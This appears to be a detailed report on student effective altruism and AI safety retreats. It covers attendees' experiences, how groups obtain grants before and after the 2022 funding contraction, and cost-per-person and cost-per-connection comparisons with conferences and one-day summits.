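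Saturday was full of talks, small group discussions and one-on-ones. The student spent almost every minute from 10 a.m. to 5 a.m. thinking or talking, and later thought the late night was the most likely cause of the cold they caught. Bau, who gave the only talk from academia that day, advised the student to begin a PhD only if they had something they felt they needed to teach others. Eric Gan of Redwood Research suggested criticizing companies but not the people who work at them.

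Many speakers thought AI might automate research within two to three years. People also talked a great deal about artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arriving within two to six years. People at the 2026 workshop expected superintelligence by 2032 at the latest, whereas a UCLA forecast of just under 15 years would have put AGI, a less demanding milestone, close to 2037.

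These forecasts made the student doubt whether an academic career would have enough impact. A PhD often takes five years or more, so someone who expects superintelligence in three has little reason to start one. On the bus back to Boston, the student half argued with others about academia and timelines. Someone had noticed the student talking about "true knowledge" that AI couldn't replace, and the student wondered whether this belief was just a way of coping.

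The student's plans changed less than their opinions. They still intended to go to graduate school, but wanted to do more outside research and had begun to think that working at OpenAI might not be inherently wrong. They still favored strict regulation and were surprised to learn that many researchers who expected superintelligence soon also favored it, though some of those researchers seemed to think it wasn't realistic.

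After nearly 48 hours of conversation about AI safety, one student got off the bus at MIT and sat thinking. For the next couple of days they had what they call an "alone" feeling, more reflective than depressing, and they found that other workshop attendees have it too. Follow-up messages after retreats usually concern next steps. Organizers could also ask how people are doing, since they have just spent a weekend discussing the possible end of humanity.

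### Other retreats in 2025 and 2026

In Britain, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) holds two overnight workshops a year, one in winter and one in spring. They typically run from Friday evening to Monday morning, one night longer than most American retreats. According to CAISH's *Overnight Workshops*, the program includes talks, small group discussions, speed meetings and research walkthroughs, in which a researcher takes people through a piece of work. The organizers leave plenty of time for socializing and being outdoors. Past speakers have come from DeepMind, alignment research groups and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society. CAISH generally invites all its members and everyone taking its courses.

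Zurich AI Safety advertised a community retreat on Luma, an events site, for 24–26 July 2026 at a youth hostel in Richterswil, on Lake Zurich. Switzerland also has a large conference without an overnight stay. The first conference drew more than 200 people in 2025, and *Swiss AI Safety Days 2026* (2026) describes plans for over 300 in November. People can meet far more organizations at the conference, while the retreat lets them get to know a few people well.

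BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes a residential event held in Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026, which was not run by a student group. The 24 participants read primary sources on AI's capabilities and risks, and debated positions that the organizers had assigned to them. Assigning positions might have helped at UCLA, because somebody then has to argue for long timelines even if nobody there believes in them. A student told to argue for a view will probably defend it less well than someone who holds it, so this only partly replaces inviting a skeptic.

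Groups far from the main research centers have the most to gain from visiting researchers. In May 2024, two students at the University of British Columbia attended a three-day workshop run by the Global Challenges Project in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they met organizers of other groups, and they went home to start their own. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, reports that more than 50 people joined the group's programs in the first year, but fewer pursued careers in the field than Josh had expected. One possible reason was that the university had no faculty interested in AI safety and Vancouver had no significant organization working on it. A retreat could bring researchers to the students, but the group would have to fly most of the researchers in.

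### Whom to reach if time is short

Some groups don't run a retreat. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative received over 160 applications for its introductory course in 2024–25, and also ran research projects, a hackathon track and a public forum. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, lists no retreat among the group's activities, although Georgia Tech students went to the Harvard and MIT workshop that April.

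Yixiong and Parv planned to put more effort into graduate students and less into advertising to undergraduates, partly because they thought AI's dangers might arrive soon. They estimated that a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to become skilled enough for a technical job in industry, whereas most graduate students only have to redirect their research. But they advised other groups to target first-year undergraduates, who are still open to new plans and can help run a group for several years.

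An organizer from the University of Chicago disagreed with the shift away from undergraduates. Chicago's group gives beginners their first research experience. The organizer thought this brings a job in the field about a year closer, though the job may still be three or more years away, which is too late if superintelligence arrives in 2027. But the organizer argued that student groups can accomplish much more if there are at least five years left, so they should plan for that case. Students who are most serious about acting soon tend to drop out of college, as three at Chicago had, and those who stay have already accepted a longer wait. The organizer admitted that they considered short timelines less likely than most other organizers did and may have looked for arguments that suited this view.

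Yixiong and Parv replied that fewer than 5 percent of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had no exposure to research. They thought it was more valuable to help students publish their first work on AI safety, and they wanted to keep research places for the best people.

Georgia Tech's admissions the following year only partly followed the plan. In fall 2025, the group accepted 27 of 54 graduate applicants to its technical course but only 18 of 67 undergraduates. In spring 2026, with fewer applications and more places, it accepted 28 of 35 graduate students and 38 of 50 undergraduates. The group apparently preferred graduate students when places were limited, perhaps because they were better qualified, and accepted most undergraduates when it had room.

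*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative retrospective 2025 2026* again lists no retreat run by the group. The group took promising members and organizers on two trips, one to meet people in policy in Washington and one to a research conference in Berkeley. On campus, its leaders had about four one-on-ones a week with new people. They argue that students need frequent contact before they will consider a different career, which is a reason to prefer weekly meetings to one intense weekend. More than 15 members found paid fellowships or jobs in AI safety that year. This shows that a group can have a good year without a retreat, but there is no comparison group to show whether Georgia Tech's approach works better than one.

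A retreat for graduate students would probably differ from one for undergraduates, because a doctoral student already has a supervisor and a research topic, and may care less about career talks than about which problems to work on next. *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* announced a one-day event of this kind, with no overnight stay, for faculty, postdocs and PhD students in September 2026.

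## Grants for retreats before and after the 2022 funding contraction

The Bass Lake retreat cost about $15,000, and the Centre for Effective Altruism gave the organizers a one-time grant of $13,000 toward it. Most of the money went to the three houses, followed by catering and small purchases such as breakfast food and toiletries. Kennan McClung, an adviser at the Centre, helped AK and colleagues through the funding process. The Centre asked the organizers to have attendees fill in its feedback form, and 43 of the 63 people did. The organizers also sent out their own form with questions the Centre hadn't asked, and got 39 replies.

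### How a group applies

EA groups usually apply for a Group Support Grant (formerly Group Support Funding), which can cover up to 12 months of expenses. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Grants*, someone who helps run the group must first become a "Funding Approved Organizer", which involves a form and a 20-to-25-minute interview about EA and how to run a group. About three-quarters of active lead organizers pass. Those who fail can try again after six months, but the group loses its application unless another main organizer applies within two weeks.

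The organizer enters the group's planned spending in a budget template. The Centre readily pays for snacks, books and rooms, but only "sometimes" for retreats, because they cost more and are harder to organize. It allows up to $150 per person for two nights, based on San Francisco prices, and at most one retreat every six months. First-time applicants are less likely to get money for a retreat. The grants never pay organizers for their time.

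A retreat can take up most of a group's budget. By default, small groups get $400 to $1,500 for a whole year and medium-sized groups get $1,500 to $4,500. At the maximum rate, a retreat for 15 people, the median for the university retreats Farestvedt studied, would cost $2,250. A retreat for 63 people would cost $9,450 at the same rate, so the Bass Lake grant was well above the usual limit. Organizers can exceed the guidelines if they justify it, and a retreat for students from eight universities may be easier to justify than one for a single group.

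The Centre takes about a month on average to decide, and recommends applying two months ahead. After approval, it asks questions to prevent fraud and sends an agreement to sign within two weeks. The money arrives about a week later in Britain and the United States, and more slowly in some other countries, most commonly India. Most groups have it sent to a personal bank account. Organizers must keep receipts for anything over $500, get permission before changing how they spend the money, and either return what is left over or reapply to use it. They also report halfway through the grant and at the end. Many groups have had later grants delayed because they hadn't sent in a report.

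The Bath group's grant came through only the day before its nine members left in June 2026. The organizer found this very stressful and, in *Reflections on the EA Bath Retreat 2026*, advises others to apply months in advance. Organizers have normally booked a house by the day before a retreat, so a refusal that late could leave them with the bill. Even after approval, a group on the Centre's timetable may wait another three weeks for the money. This favors groups whose organizers can pay a deposit themselves.

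### Abundant money in 2022

Applying for grants was once much easier. The Centre offered groups a lump sum without asking for a budget, and could pay urgent grants within two to seven days. It told groups that most of them could usefully spend more than they had before.

Part of the movement's new money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX's charitable foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 and quickly became a major funder of longtermist and EA organizations. Some effective altruists were already uneasy about how much the movement was spending. In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, Rosenfeld (2022) welcomed the money but warned that people often saw the spending as wasteful and self-serving. The post appeared on 12 April, two days after the first Midwest retreat ended.

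That summer, Open Philanthropy launched a fellowship that paid student organizers for their time and covered their groups' expenses. Bergal and Zabel explained the program in August 2022. Zabel wrote that there was an "abundance of funding" but a shortage of people motivated to work on longtermist projects, so cost-effectiveness wasn't always the most useful way to think about spending. In Zabel's example, raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a very strong group by 5 percentage points. Zabel knew that such spending might look frivolous, but preferred explaining it to avoiding it.

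Bergal also listed useful projects that nobody was clearly responsible for. One was running events where promising group members could meet professionals, as the Midwest organizers had largely done in April.

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build the EA movement, stopped accepting most applications from university groups in August 2022, before FTX collapsed. It had too few staff, and its managers thought Open Philanthropy could give student groups more careful attention. They also expected Open Philanthropy to be somewhat stricter. The Fund had approved just under 85 percent of university groups' applications, compared with about 68 percent at Open Philanthropy. Retreats shared by several universities could still get money from the Fund.

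### After FTX collapsed

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. They said in a statement that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had financed them. Reynolds (2022) reported the next day, in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, that they expected many grants they had already committed to would never be paid.

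On the day the FTX Future Fund team resigned, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants, including those for growing the EA community. Karnofsky (2022) explained in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that without FTX, more projects would compete for Open Philanthropy's money. He added that Open Philanthropy would have had to become more selective even if FTX had survived, because a fall in Meta's share price had reduced the wealth of its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the number of longtermist projects was growing.

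The pause exempted some urgent grants that were likely to meet the new standard, especially small ones. A student retreat was small enough to qualify. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people who had lost FTX money, including those building the longtermist community, but judged them by the same standard as other applicants.

The pause ended around the end of December. To set a new standard, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months and considered how far down the list they could afford to fund. In January 2023, Karnofsky reported that between 40 and 70 percent of that money would have met the new standard. He still expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder. Student groups therefore faced more competition for grants.

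The EA Infrastructure Fund had a more direct shortage because it depended on donations. EA Funds' *June 2023* (2023) warned that the Fund would be unable to make about $3.5 million in worthwhile grants over six months if donations stayed at their level since FTX's collapse. On 29 August, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) appealed for help. By 13 September the Fund had raised about $500,000, and matching money from Open Philanthropy brought the total to about $1.5 million. Linch no longer considered the Fund very short of money for the next six months. The shortage mattered to organizers of regional retreats because the Fund was one of the few places where they could apply for grants.

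The scandal may also have made EA less attractive to students. In the Netherlands, about 291 students completed an introductory course at a university EA group in 2022, compared with about 212 in 2023. Organizers there reported much less interest in EA programs but a lot of interest in AI safety. When fewer students finish the course, a group has fewer people to take on a retreat, whatever its budget.

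### Changes that had other causes

Later changes in funding had less to do with money than the 2022 contraction did. In December 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that it would stop funding EA student groups and leave them to the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) explained that making small grants to student groups well takes a lot of attention, and that the Centre already mentored their organizers. Rose stressed that Open Philanthropy still thought student groups were valuable.

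The transfer gave organizers less freedom in how they spent their grants. The Centre's university groups team pointed out that Open Philanthropy's grants for group expenses had been flexible, while the Centre sets amounts for particular items. A group with a flexible grant could spend less on pizza during the semester and rent a better house with the savings, but under the Centre's rules it needs permission to do this.

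Open Philanthropy also stopped paying new undergraduate organizers, including those who ran AI safety groups. Its surveys had found that pay made organizers more motivated and led them to work longer hours, but organizers also reported that other students often had a mildly or moderately negative view of the pay. Rose decided that students who already have to explain unusual ideas shouldn't have to defend their pay too. Open Philanthropy kept paying for retreats because their benefits seemed to justify the cost better, though Rose admitted that retreats were also unusual at some universities.

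The commenter Habryka objected that choosing less cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money, and that organizers would have to explain why a movement devoted to cost-effectiveness was ignoring it. Another reader replied that generous pay can make it harder to persuade students to be altruistic, and that paid organizers may do more work without being better value. Losing pay could also affect retreats, since a large one takes months to plan. One organizer said that a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy had mattered most in getting a group started.

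The Centre couldn't pay any grants to groups from 1 June to 31 July 2025 because it was legally separating from its parent organization, Effective Ventures. Jemima (2025) announced this on 9 May in *Important announcement for groups* and expected it mainly to affect universities whose semesters start around then, such as some in Australia, Brazil and India. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which is sometimes an alternative source of money, stopped processing new grants for the same two months. Nicole S and calebp (2025) had announced that pause on 5 May in *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June*.

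Payments resumed on 11 August 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Apply now* says that too few groups have applied in the past, which does not suggest that the Centre was short of money for them. The Centre also closed its program for urgent grants of up to $5,000 because it was little faster than prioritizing an ordinary application. A reader noticed that the Centre's website gave the limit for a retreat as $15 per person, while a more detailed document gave $150. Jemima confirmed that $150 was correct.

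| Date | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | EA Infrastructure Fund stops funding most university groups | Too few staff |
| November 2022 | FTX Future Fund stops making grants | Collapse of FTX |
| November–December 2022 | Open Philanthropy pauses most new longtermist grants | Loss of FTX money, lower share prices and more projects |
| December 2024 | Open Philanthropy transfers EA student groups to the Centre | Staff attention |
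| June–July 2025 | The Centre and the EA Infrastructure Fund pause payments | Legal separation |
| July 2025 | Open Philanthropy transfers AI safety student groups to Kairos | More active support for organizers |

The larger city and national groups had a similar change in 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* announced that EA Funds would take over their grants. The groups would keep their funding but lose the Centre's other support, which had taken up too much of a small team's time.

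### Did less money change the retreats themselves?

Many features of today's cheaper retreats predate the loss of FTX's money. Yale's students were sharing beds in rented houses in 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism now advises organizers to choose a cozy venue over an expensive one, and suggests candles to make a cheap house feel like home. Its limit of $150 per person gives organizers a practical reason to follow this advice, but the Centre presents the advice as a way to create a better atmosphere and doesn't mention a shortage of money.

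Cooking together also saves money, but again the Centre recommends it because attendees usually enjoy it. Without figures for how many groups cooked before 2022, there is no way to tell whether the practice has become more common.

Worries about luxury came from having too much money, since both Rosenfeld's post and the dispute over the word "retreat" preceded FTX's collapse, though the scandal probably made organizers more sensitive to them. According to the Centre's 2024 guidance, attendees commonly worry that the money for their retreat could do more good elsewhere.

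Regional retreats also began during the funding boom, and organizers mostly give social reasons for them. The Bath organizer thought nine people were too few, partly because they all knew one another already, and considered holding the next retreat with another university. A reader who had been on a joint retreat with Cambridge and Warwick agreed that new people made it livelier. Neither mentioned that sharing a retreat can spread the cost of a venue.

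Single-subject retreats have several causes. UCLA held its forecasting retreat in 2022, when money was plentiful, and Levin later preferred such events because of their cost and purpose, not because funding had fallen. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy also began to encourage groups focused on AI safety, and such groups naturally hold retreats on that subject.

The contraction probably had its clearest effects on how many retreats groups hold and how much help they get. UCLA's plan for monthly retreats would exceed the Centre's current limit of one every six months, and Canopy's business depended on groups that had money but no time. Even these effects are hard to separate from changes in opinion, because Levin and others were becoming less enthusiastic about general retreats at about the same time.

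### Money for AI safety groups

The Centre doesn't give Group Support Grants to AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy funded these groups directly until July 2025, and Rose's 2024 announcement lists retreats among the expenses Open Philanthropy would continue to cover. It then passed most of the groups to Kairos, explaining that student organizers benefit from more active support than it had been able to give.

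*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 22 July 2025) sets out Kairos's terms. Each group starts with $500, then drafts a longer-term budget with the help of an experienced organizer. Kairos planned to fund groups at about the same level as Open Philanthropy had. Most groups receive a payment card with a spending limit, so students don't have to keep a grant in their own bank accounts. The initial $500 would pay for only three people at the Centre's maximum retreat rate, so a group would need to include a retreat in its longer-term budget.

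Experienced organizers can apply for money without mentoring, including extra money for a specific activity such as a hackathon. For spring 2026, Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* lists activities including speaker events, reading groups, pizza, computing power and field trips. Retreats aren't on the list, but applicants can tick "Other" and upload a budget. Kairos promised to finish processing by 2 February any application it received by 23 November, so an organizer planning a retreat early in the semester would have had little time to book a house.

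In the second half of 2026, Kairos announced that it had raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its program for student groups had grown from 15 organizers per semester to more than 100. The $50 million also has to pay for a large research training program, new organizations, and a staff that had grown from 3 to 12 since January and was still expanding.

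Some of the money pays for weekends that resemble student retreats but are run by Kairos. Kairos has taken over the Global Challenges Project's workshops and expected to hold six in person between June and November 2026, each with about 30 people. It considers short residential workshops the best way it knows to get people who already understand AI safety to work on it full time. Kairos wrote this while recruiting staff for the workshops, and it offers no comparison with other programs. Levin made a similar claim for retreats in 2022. One reader worried that Kairos was taking on too many new projects at once.

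The announcement doesn't specifically mention student-run retreats, so it is less clear whether the $50 million will also pay for them. Kairos plans to "support more student-run events" and to fund regional organizers who each help several groups, and either could lead to more retreats. Students who also belong to an EA group can seek money from the Centre, which will fund AI safety projects run by EA groups.

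## What a retreat costs compared with a conference or a one-day summit

EA Belgium spent about €11 per person on its 2023 summer retreat and €18 on the next one. Jeroen explains in *A small case for small events* that a volunteer lent the group a house, a garden and a large tent, so the organizers paid only for food. Contributions from 13 people the first year and 12 the second more than covered the food. Only five to eight of them stayed overnight, mostly in the living room.

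Most groups have to rent a venue. At the 15 retreats Farestvedt studied, this took an average of 60 percent of the budget. The median grant was $2,061 for a university retreat and $6,202 for a city or national one. Dividing by median attendance gives about $137 and $214 per person. These figures are approximate, because the retreat with the median grant may not have had the median attendance. They also leave out attendee fees. Forty percent of the retreats charged a fee, which averaged $44.50, so a university retreat with a fee may have cost closer to $180 per person.

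The highest figure is an average of $1,573 per person for seven retreats in late 2022, about 11 times the figure for university retreats. It comes from *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (2023) by Ollie Base, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism's program for community events.

| Retreat | Date | People | Cost per person | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
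| Czech weekend | March 2018 | 25 | €75 | Expenses, without organizers' time |
| Base's seven retreats | Late 2022 | 129 in total | $1,573 | Expenses, some travel, organizers' and Centre staff's time |
| EA Belgium | 2023 and 2024 | 18 and 17 | €11 and €18 | Food |
| University retreats | About 2022–2024 | 15 (median) | $137 | The Centre's grant |
| City and national retreats | About 2022–2024 | 29 (median) | $214 | The Centre's grant |
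| French retreat | 2025 | 65 | €156 | Expenses and the organizer's time |
| Bass Lake | April 2026 | 63 | $238 | Housing, food and supplies |

### Organizers' time

Student organizers usually work unpaid, so their time rarely appears in a budget. CZEA estimated that planning the Czech weekend, developing its activities and analyzing the feedback took about 200 hours, or eight hours per attendee. Levin spent only 10 to 12 hours on the Harvard weekend, which used ready-made meals and workshops. A policy retreat in Washington took Levin about 35 hours, mostly for logistics and writing to guests, but Levin still guessed that it was better value than the Harvard weekend.

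The six organizers of the first Midwest retreat estimated that they spent about 80 hours preparing, but didn't say whether this was the total or the time each of them spent. The total was probably well over 80 hours, because they held about 16 hours of meetings, which would come to 96 person-hours if all six attended.

Including the value of organizers' time can reverse a cost comparison. The Czech weekend cost less than half as much per person as the French retreat, but only the French figure includes organizer time. If the Czech organizers' time was worth €20 an hour, their weekend cost €235 per person, compared with €156 in France. The two costs are equal at about €10 an hour, ignoring seven years of inflation.

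Counting organizers' time raises the cost per person most at small retreats, because booking a house takes about as long for 15 people as for 30. At $20 an hour, 80 hours of work would add $107 per person to the median university retreat, for a total of $244. If the organizers needed only 11 hours, as Levin did, the total would be $152 per person.

Attendees also give up more time for a weekend retreat than for a one-day event. However, Farestvedt found that students would mostly have studied or taken the weekend off, whereas people at conferences may be taking time away from jobs that already do a lot of good.

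### Base's comparison with conferences

Base compared the seven retreats with five EAGx conferences, which local organizers run with the Centre's support. The conferences cost about $3.14 million for 3,568 people, or about $880 per person. The retreats cost about $203,000 for 129 people, or about $1,570 per person.

Most of the seven brought together group organizers, including those in Africa, Asia, and Australia and New Zealand, and one was about wild animal welfare policy. None was a student group's weekend. Their cost per person was similar to that of the Centre's main EA Global conferences, roughly $1,500 to $2,500 according to *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023).

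Base surveyed about 500 attendees three to eight months after the events and asked how many new connections they had made, meaning people they met there and would now feel comfortable asking for a favor. The average was 6.8 at retreats and 7.1 at conferences. Base had expected retreats to do better, and concluded that retreats offered about the same value per person for nearly twice the money.

Base also asked organizers what they would have done without the Centre's money, and estimated from their answers that 35 percent of the retreats' value would have arisen anyway, compared with 16 percent for the conferences. After this adjustment, each additional connection cost $310 at a retreat and $152 at a conference. The adjustment makes sense for the Centre, which wants to know what its own grants achieve. It matters less to a student group choosing between two events, since the retreats' percentage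 is higher partly because their organizers could have applied to other funders.

Conferences also cost less on two other measures. Connections that might speed up someone's career cost $797 each at retreats and $378 at conferences. For the second measure, Base scored attendees' written accounts, from 1 point for meeting someone inspiring to 50 for starting a project. Each point cost $1,711 at retreats and $1,219 at conferences.

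A reader suspected that a few very high scores caused the second result. When Base capped every score at 5, the costs became $1,724 and $1,639, almost the same. All 18 capped answers came from conference attendees, but so did about 90 percent of all responses. With more answers from retreats, Base might have found high scores there too.

Base's best guess was that conferences were 1.8 times as cost-effective as retreats, or 1.5 times without the adjustment for what would have happened anyway. Base considered anything from 0.7 to 3 times plausible and was about 75 percent confident that conferences were more cost-effective.

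### The case for one-day summits

*Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)* argues that groups should usually hold a one-day summit instead of a retreat, though its author enjoys retreats and has organized many. A typical retreat has about 20 attendees, who often pay nothing, while a summit has at least 60 and sometimes 200. If each person benefits about equally, the summit achieves more for the money. The author would rather have two to five times as many people at a one-day event for a similar cost. The piece also argues that a group that can manage only one event a year should hold a summit, and that a group large enough for an EAGx conference should hold that first.

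The Centre tried three summits in 2024, in Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa. In January 2025 it invited applications for more, and it supported nine that year at the same cost per attendance, according to its review of the year.

The post's author wanted to know what a summit costs, but neither the post nor its replies include a figure. Summits in 2024 and 2025 generally cost $10,000 to $30,000 and took 150 to 400 hours to organize. Sargent spent $17,000 on the one in Santiago, including $2,744 to pay organizers. Only 87 of the 133 people who registered came, which raised the cost per person from about $154 to $195.

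The one-day EA summit in central Paris in 2025 cost more per person than a whole weekend at the French retreat that year. EA France's *EA Summit 2025 Paris retrospective* reports that fees of €3,978 covered 9.9 percent of expenses, which implies a total of about €40,000, or €185 for each of the 217 participants.

Groups that didn't have to pay for a large venue spent much less. The organizers in Christchurch got rooms at a medical school for free and spent $7,603 on 70 people, not counting their own pay, according to *EANZ Summit 2025 retrospective*. About a quarter of the money subsidized attendees' flights. A smaller conference in Sheffield cost £1,765 for 35 people, according to *EA North 2025 retrospective*.

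| Event | Date | People | Cost per person | Organizers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, one day | April 2025 | 35 | £50 | Not stated |
| Santiago summit | July 2025 | 87 | $195 | Included |
| Paris summit | September 2025 | 217 | about €185 | Mostly included |
| Christchurch summit | 2025 | 70 | $109 | Excluded |
| Five EAGx conferences | Late 2022 | 3,568 in total | $880 | Included |
| EAGxAmsterdam | December 2025 | 517 | €387 | Included |

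The claim that a summit can serve two to five times as many people for the same money holds for only some of these events. The $15,000 spent on 63 people at Bass Lake would have paid for about 77 at Santiago's cost per person, or 138 at Christchurch's. Santiago cost more per person than the median university retreat, unless the retreat organizers' time is counted.

Counting organizers' time makes summits look cheaper relative to retreats, because summits spread that time over more people. Without it, the Czech weekend cost about half as much per person as the Paris summit. EA France's staff and a hired project manager worked about 478 paid hours on the summit, or 2.2 hours per participant, compared with eight per participant at the Czech weekend. If that time is valued at €20 an hour for both events, the weekend cost €235 per person and the summit about €190. EA France's volunteers gave at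 least another 100 hours, which would narrow the gap slightly.

Base had also argued that larger events are cheaper per person. That seems true of conferences. Herbert's *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reports 36 percent more attendees than at the Dutch conference the year before and a 34 percent lower cost per attendee. Total spending also fell by about a tenth, so the larger crowd can't be the whole explanation. Larger retreats, however, cost more per person, with $137 at the median university retreat, $214 at the median city or national one and $238 at Bass Lake. A bigger group needs more beds and food, and may have to rent several houses.

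### Cost per new connection

The calculation below compares the events on Base's simplest measure, the cost per person divided by the average number of new connections. It leaves out Base's adjustment for what would have happened anyway, because most organizers didn't estimate that. The assumed exchange rates are $1.17 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound.

Farestvedt doesn't give an average number of connections for university retreats, so the calculation uses one from the Netherlands. A Dutch organizer who replied to Base reported an average of 4.6 connections across four retreats, and said the most expensive of the first three cost €260 per person, excluding staff time. The Belgian retreats had similar averages, 4.4 and 5.3.

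| Event | Cost per person | New connections per person | Cost per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base's retreats, 2022 | $1,573 | 6.8 | $231 |
| Base's conferences, 2022 | $880 | 7.1 | $124 |
| University retreat, organizers' time free | $137 | 4.6 | $30 |
| University retreat, 80 hours at $20 | $244 | 4.6 | $53 |
| Santiago summit, 2025 | $195 | 4.7 | $41 |
| EAGxAmsterdam, 2025 | $453 | 10 | $45 |
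| Sheffield, 2025 | $65 | 4.6 | $14 |

Cost per person matters most in this comparison because it varies by a factor of more than 20 in this table, while the number of connections varies only by a factor of about two. Base's retreats compare badly with all the other events because they cost so much, even though people made more connections there than at the Dutch retreats.

How an ordinary university retreat compares on cost depends mainly on its organizers' time. With that time valued at $20 an hour, the retreat costs less per connection than the Santiago summit only if it takes less than about 40 hours to organize. Levin's two retreats would meet that limit, but the Czech weekend would not. The Sheffield conference costs less per connection than the university retreat either way, although its figure may leave out the organizer's time.

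The assumed number of connections matters more for groups whose members already know one another. At a retreat for 15 people, nobody can make more than 14 new connections, and most attendees will have met several of the others on campus. If the average were 2 instead of 4.6, each connection would cost $69 even if the organizers' time were counted as free. A regional retreat offers more chances to make new connections. The Bass Lake retreat, at $238 per person, would match Santiago's cost per connection if students made an average of 5.7 new connections.

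Conferences have also become cheaper since 2022. The organizers of EAGxCambridge estimated a total cost of about $67 per connection in 2023. The last three Australasian conferences cost between $382 and $452 per person before travel support, according to *EAGxAustralasia 2025 retrospective*. A fair comparison would therefore update the conference figure as well as Base's old retreat figure.

### What retreats offer for the extra money

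Some readers thought that counting connections favored events where people have many short, forgettable conversations. One had been to about five conferences and, six months later, would have asked almost nobody from them for a favor, yet still considered nearly everyone from a retreat a decade earlier a friend. But when attendees were surveyed again for Base's survey, months after the events, they reported about the same number of connections as before. That suggests the connections didn't fade quickly, though it doesn't show how strong they were.

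An event can also score well on cost per connection simply by being cheap. EAGxVirtual, an online conference in 2022, cost $50 to $80 and produced 3.7 connections per person, so each connection cost at most about $22. One for the World held an online conference for 75 people for $200. Its director didn't know anyone who thought the online format was any good, but found one retreat about ten times as valuable as the alternative use of the time.

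Supporters of retreats also pointed out that retreats and summits attract different people. In Paris, only 3.9 percent of the participants who gave their occupation were students, and half of all participants were strangers to the organizers. EA France designed the day more to introduce people to EA than to help them network. An advocate of summits agrees that people there are newer to EA on average and so may make less use of the connections they form.

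Attendees who live too far from a summit to travel on the day may have to pay for two nights in a hotel. A student from another city might therefore spend more on a free summit than on a retreat that charges a fee.

Some commenters believe that a retreat makes a later conference more useful. If so, a group with money for two events should hold one of each. The post's author answered that most groups can't afford both, and that any momentum fades if the events are a year apart. In France, applications for the national retreat fell slightly after the Paris summit, and EA France suspected that the events, six weeks apart, were too close together. This single drop is weak evidence that two events can compete for the same people, even if those who attend both benefit more.

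In a December 2025 reply to the post, Base agreed that the 2022 sample included some very expensive retreats and that groups can run retreats for much less, but noted that conferences can be cheaper too. Base still thought that outcomes per person were often similar, so organizers should pay attention to the cost per attendee. Base usually favored a larger event when the goal was to help many people find careers and the organizers didn't know them well. Base recommended retreats for smaller groups whose needs the organizers understand, such as committed members who want to study a topic in depth.

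A university group that takes 15 regular members on a retreat fits that description. Bass Lake is harder to classify, because the organizers can't have known most of the students from other campuses well.

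## What organizers claim about careers and what their surveys show

Levin guessed, "Not with much confidence", that 5 to 10 percent of attendees make a major shift in priorities, and thought the median attendee becomes only slightly more interested in EA. Levin's example of a major shift was someone who arrives thinking of EA as a good way to approach climate policy and leaves alarmed about existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential. Levin cited no survey for the figure. The figure is also about what people consider important, and a student can change their mind about that over a weekend and still take the job they had planned to take.

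The Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment called their two retreats of fall 2022 unusually impactful, even compared with other retreats, because "multiple participants at each" felt significantly more likely to pursue careers in alignment research or related fields. Many also asked about staying involved with the groups. "Multiple participants at each" could mean 4 of the 85 total attendees or 40. Some attendees were research mentors and guests from AI companies, who already worked in the field, so fewer than 85 people could have decided to move into it.

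At Bass Lake, Aiden and colleagues hoped to help students move into impactful careers by introducing them to professionals they would not otherwise have met. They published the results of their feedback forms as charts made by Claude, an AI model, and did not check the charts by hand.

The organizers of a retreat in the Philippines, where 14 of the 38 people were students, made a more precise claim. Three attendees started planning an organization in Manila to train people in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. One of them, Brian Tan, had helped run the retreat. He estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that they would not have been working together on the project that year without the retreat, and thought it had probably brought their plans forward by a month or two. By his estimate, the project would probably have happened anyway, so the retreat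 deserves only part of the credit. Few organizers make such an estimate, and without one, readers are likely to give the retreat full credit.

### Surveys before and after

Organizers of two student or national retreats asked attendees the same questions before and after the weekend. A third group published only ratings collected afterward.

| Retreat | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
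| Czech, 2018 | Effective altruists one could describe in three sentences | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Czech, 2018 | Hours a week one plans to spend on EA | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| Czech, 2018 | Knowledge of EA, from 1 to 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Midwest, 2022 | People in EA one could ask for a favor | 6.4 | 12.5 |
| Midwest, 2022 | Connection to the wider EA community, from 1 to 5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Midwest, 2022 | High-impact career at least 60 percent likely | 15 of 21 | 4 of 7 |
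| Midwest, 2026 | Net Promoter Score | None | 86 |

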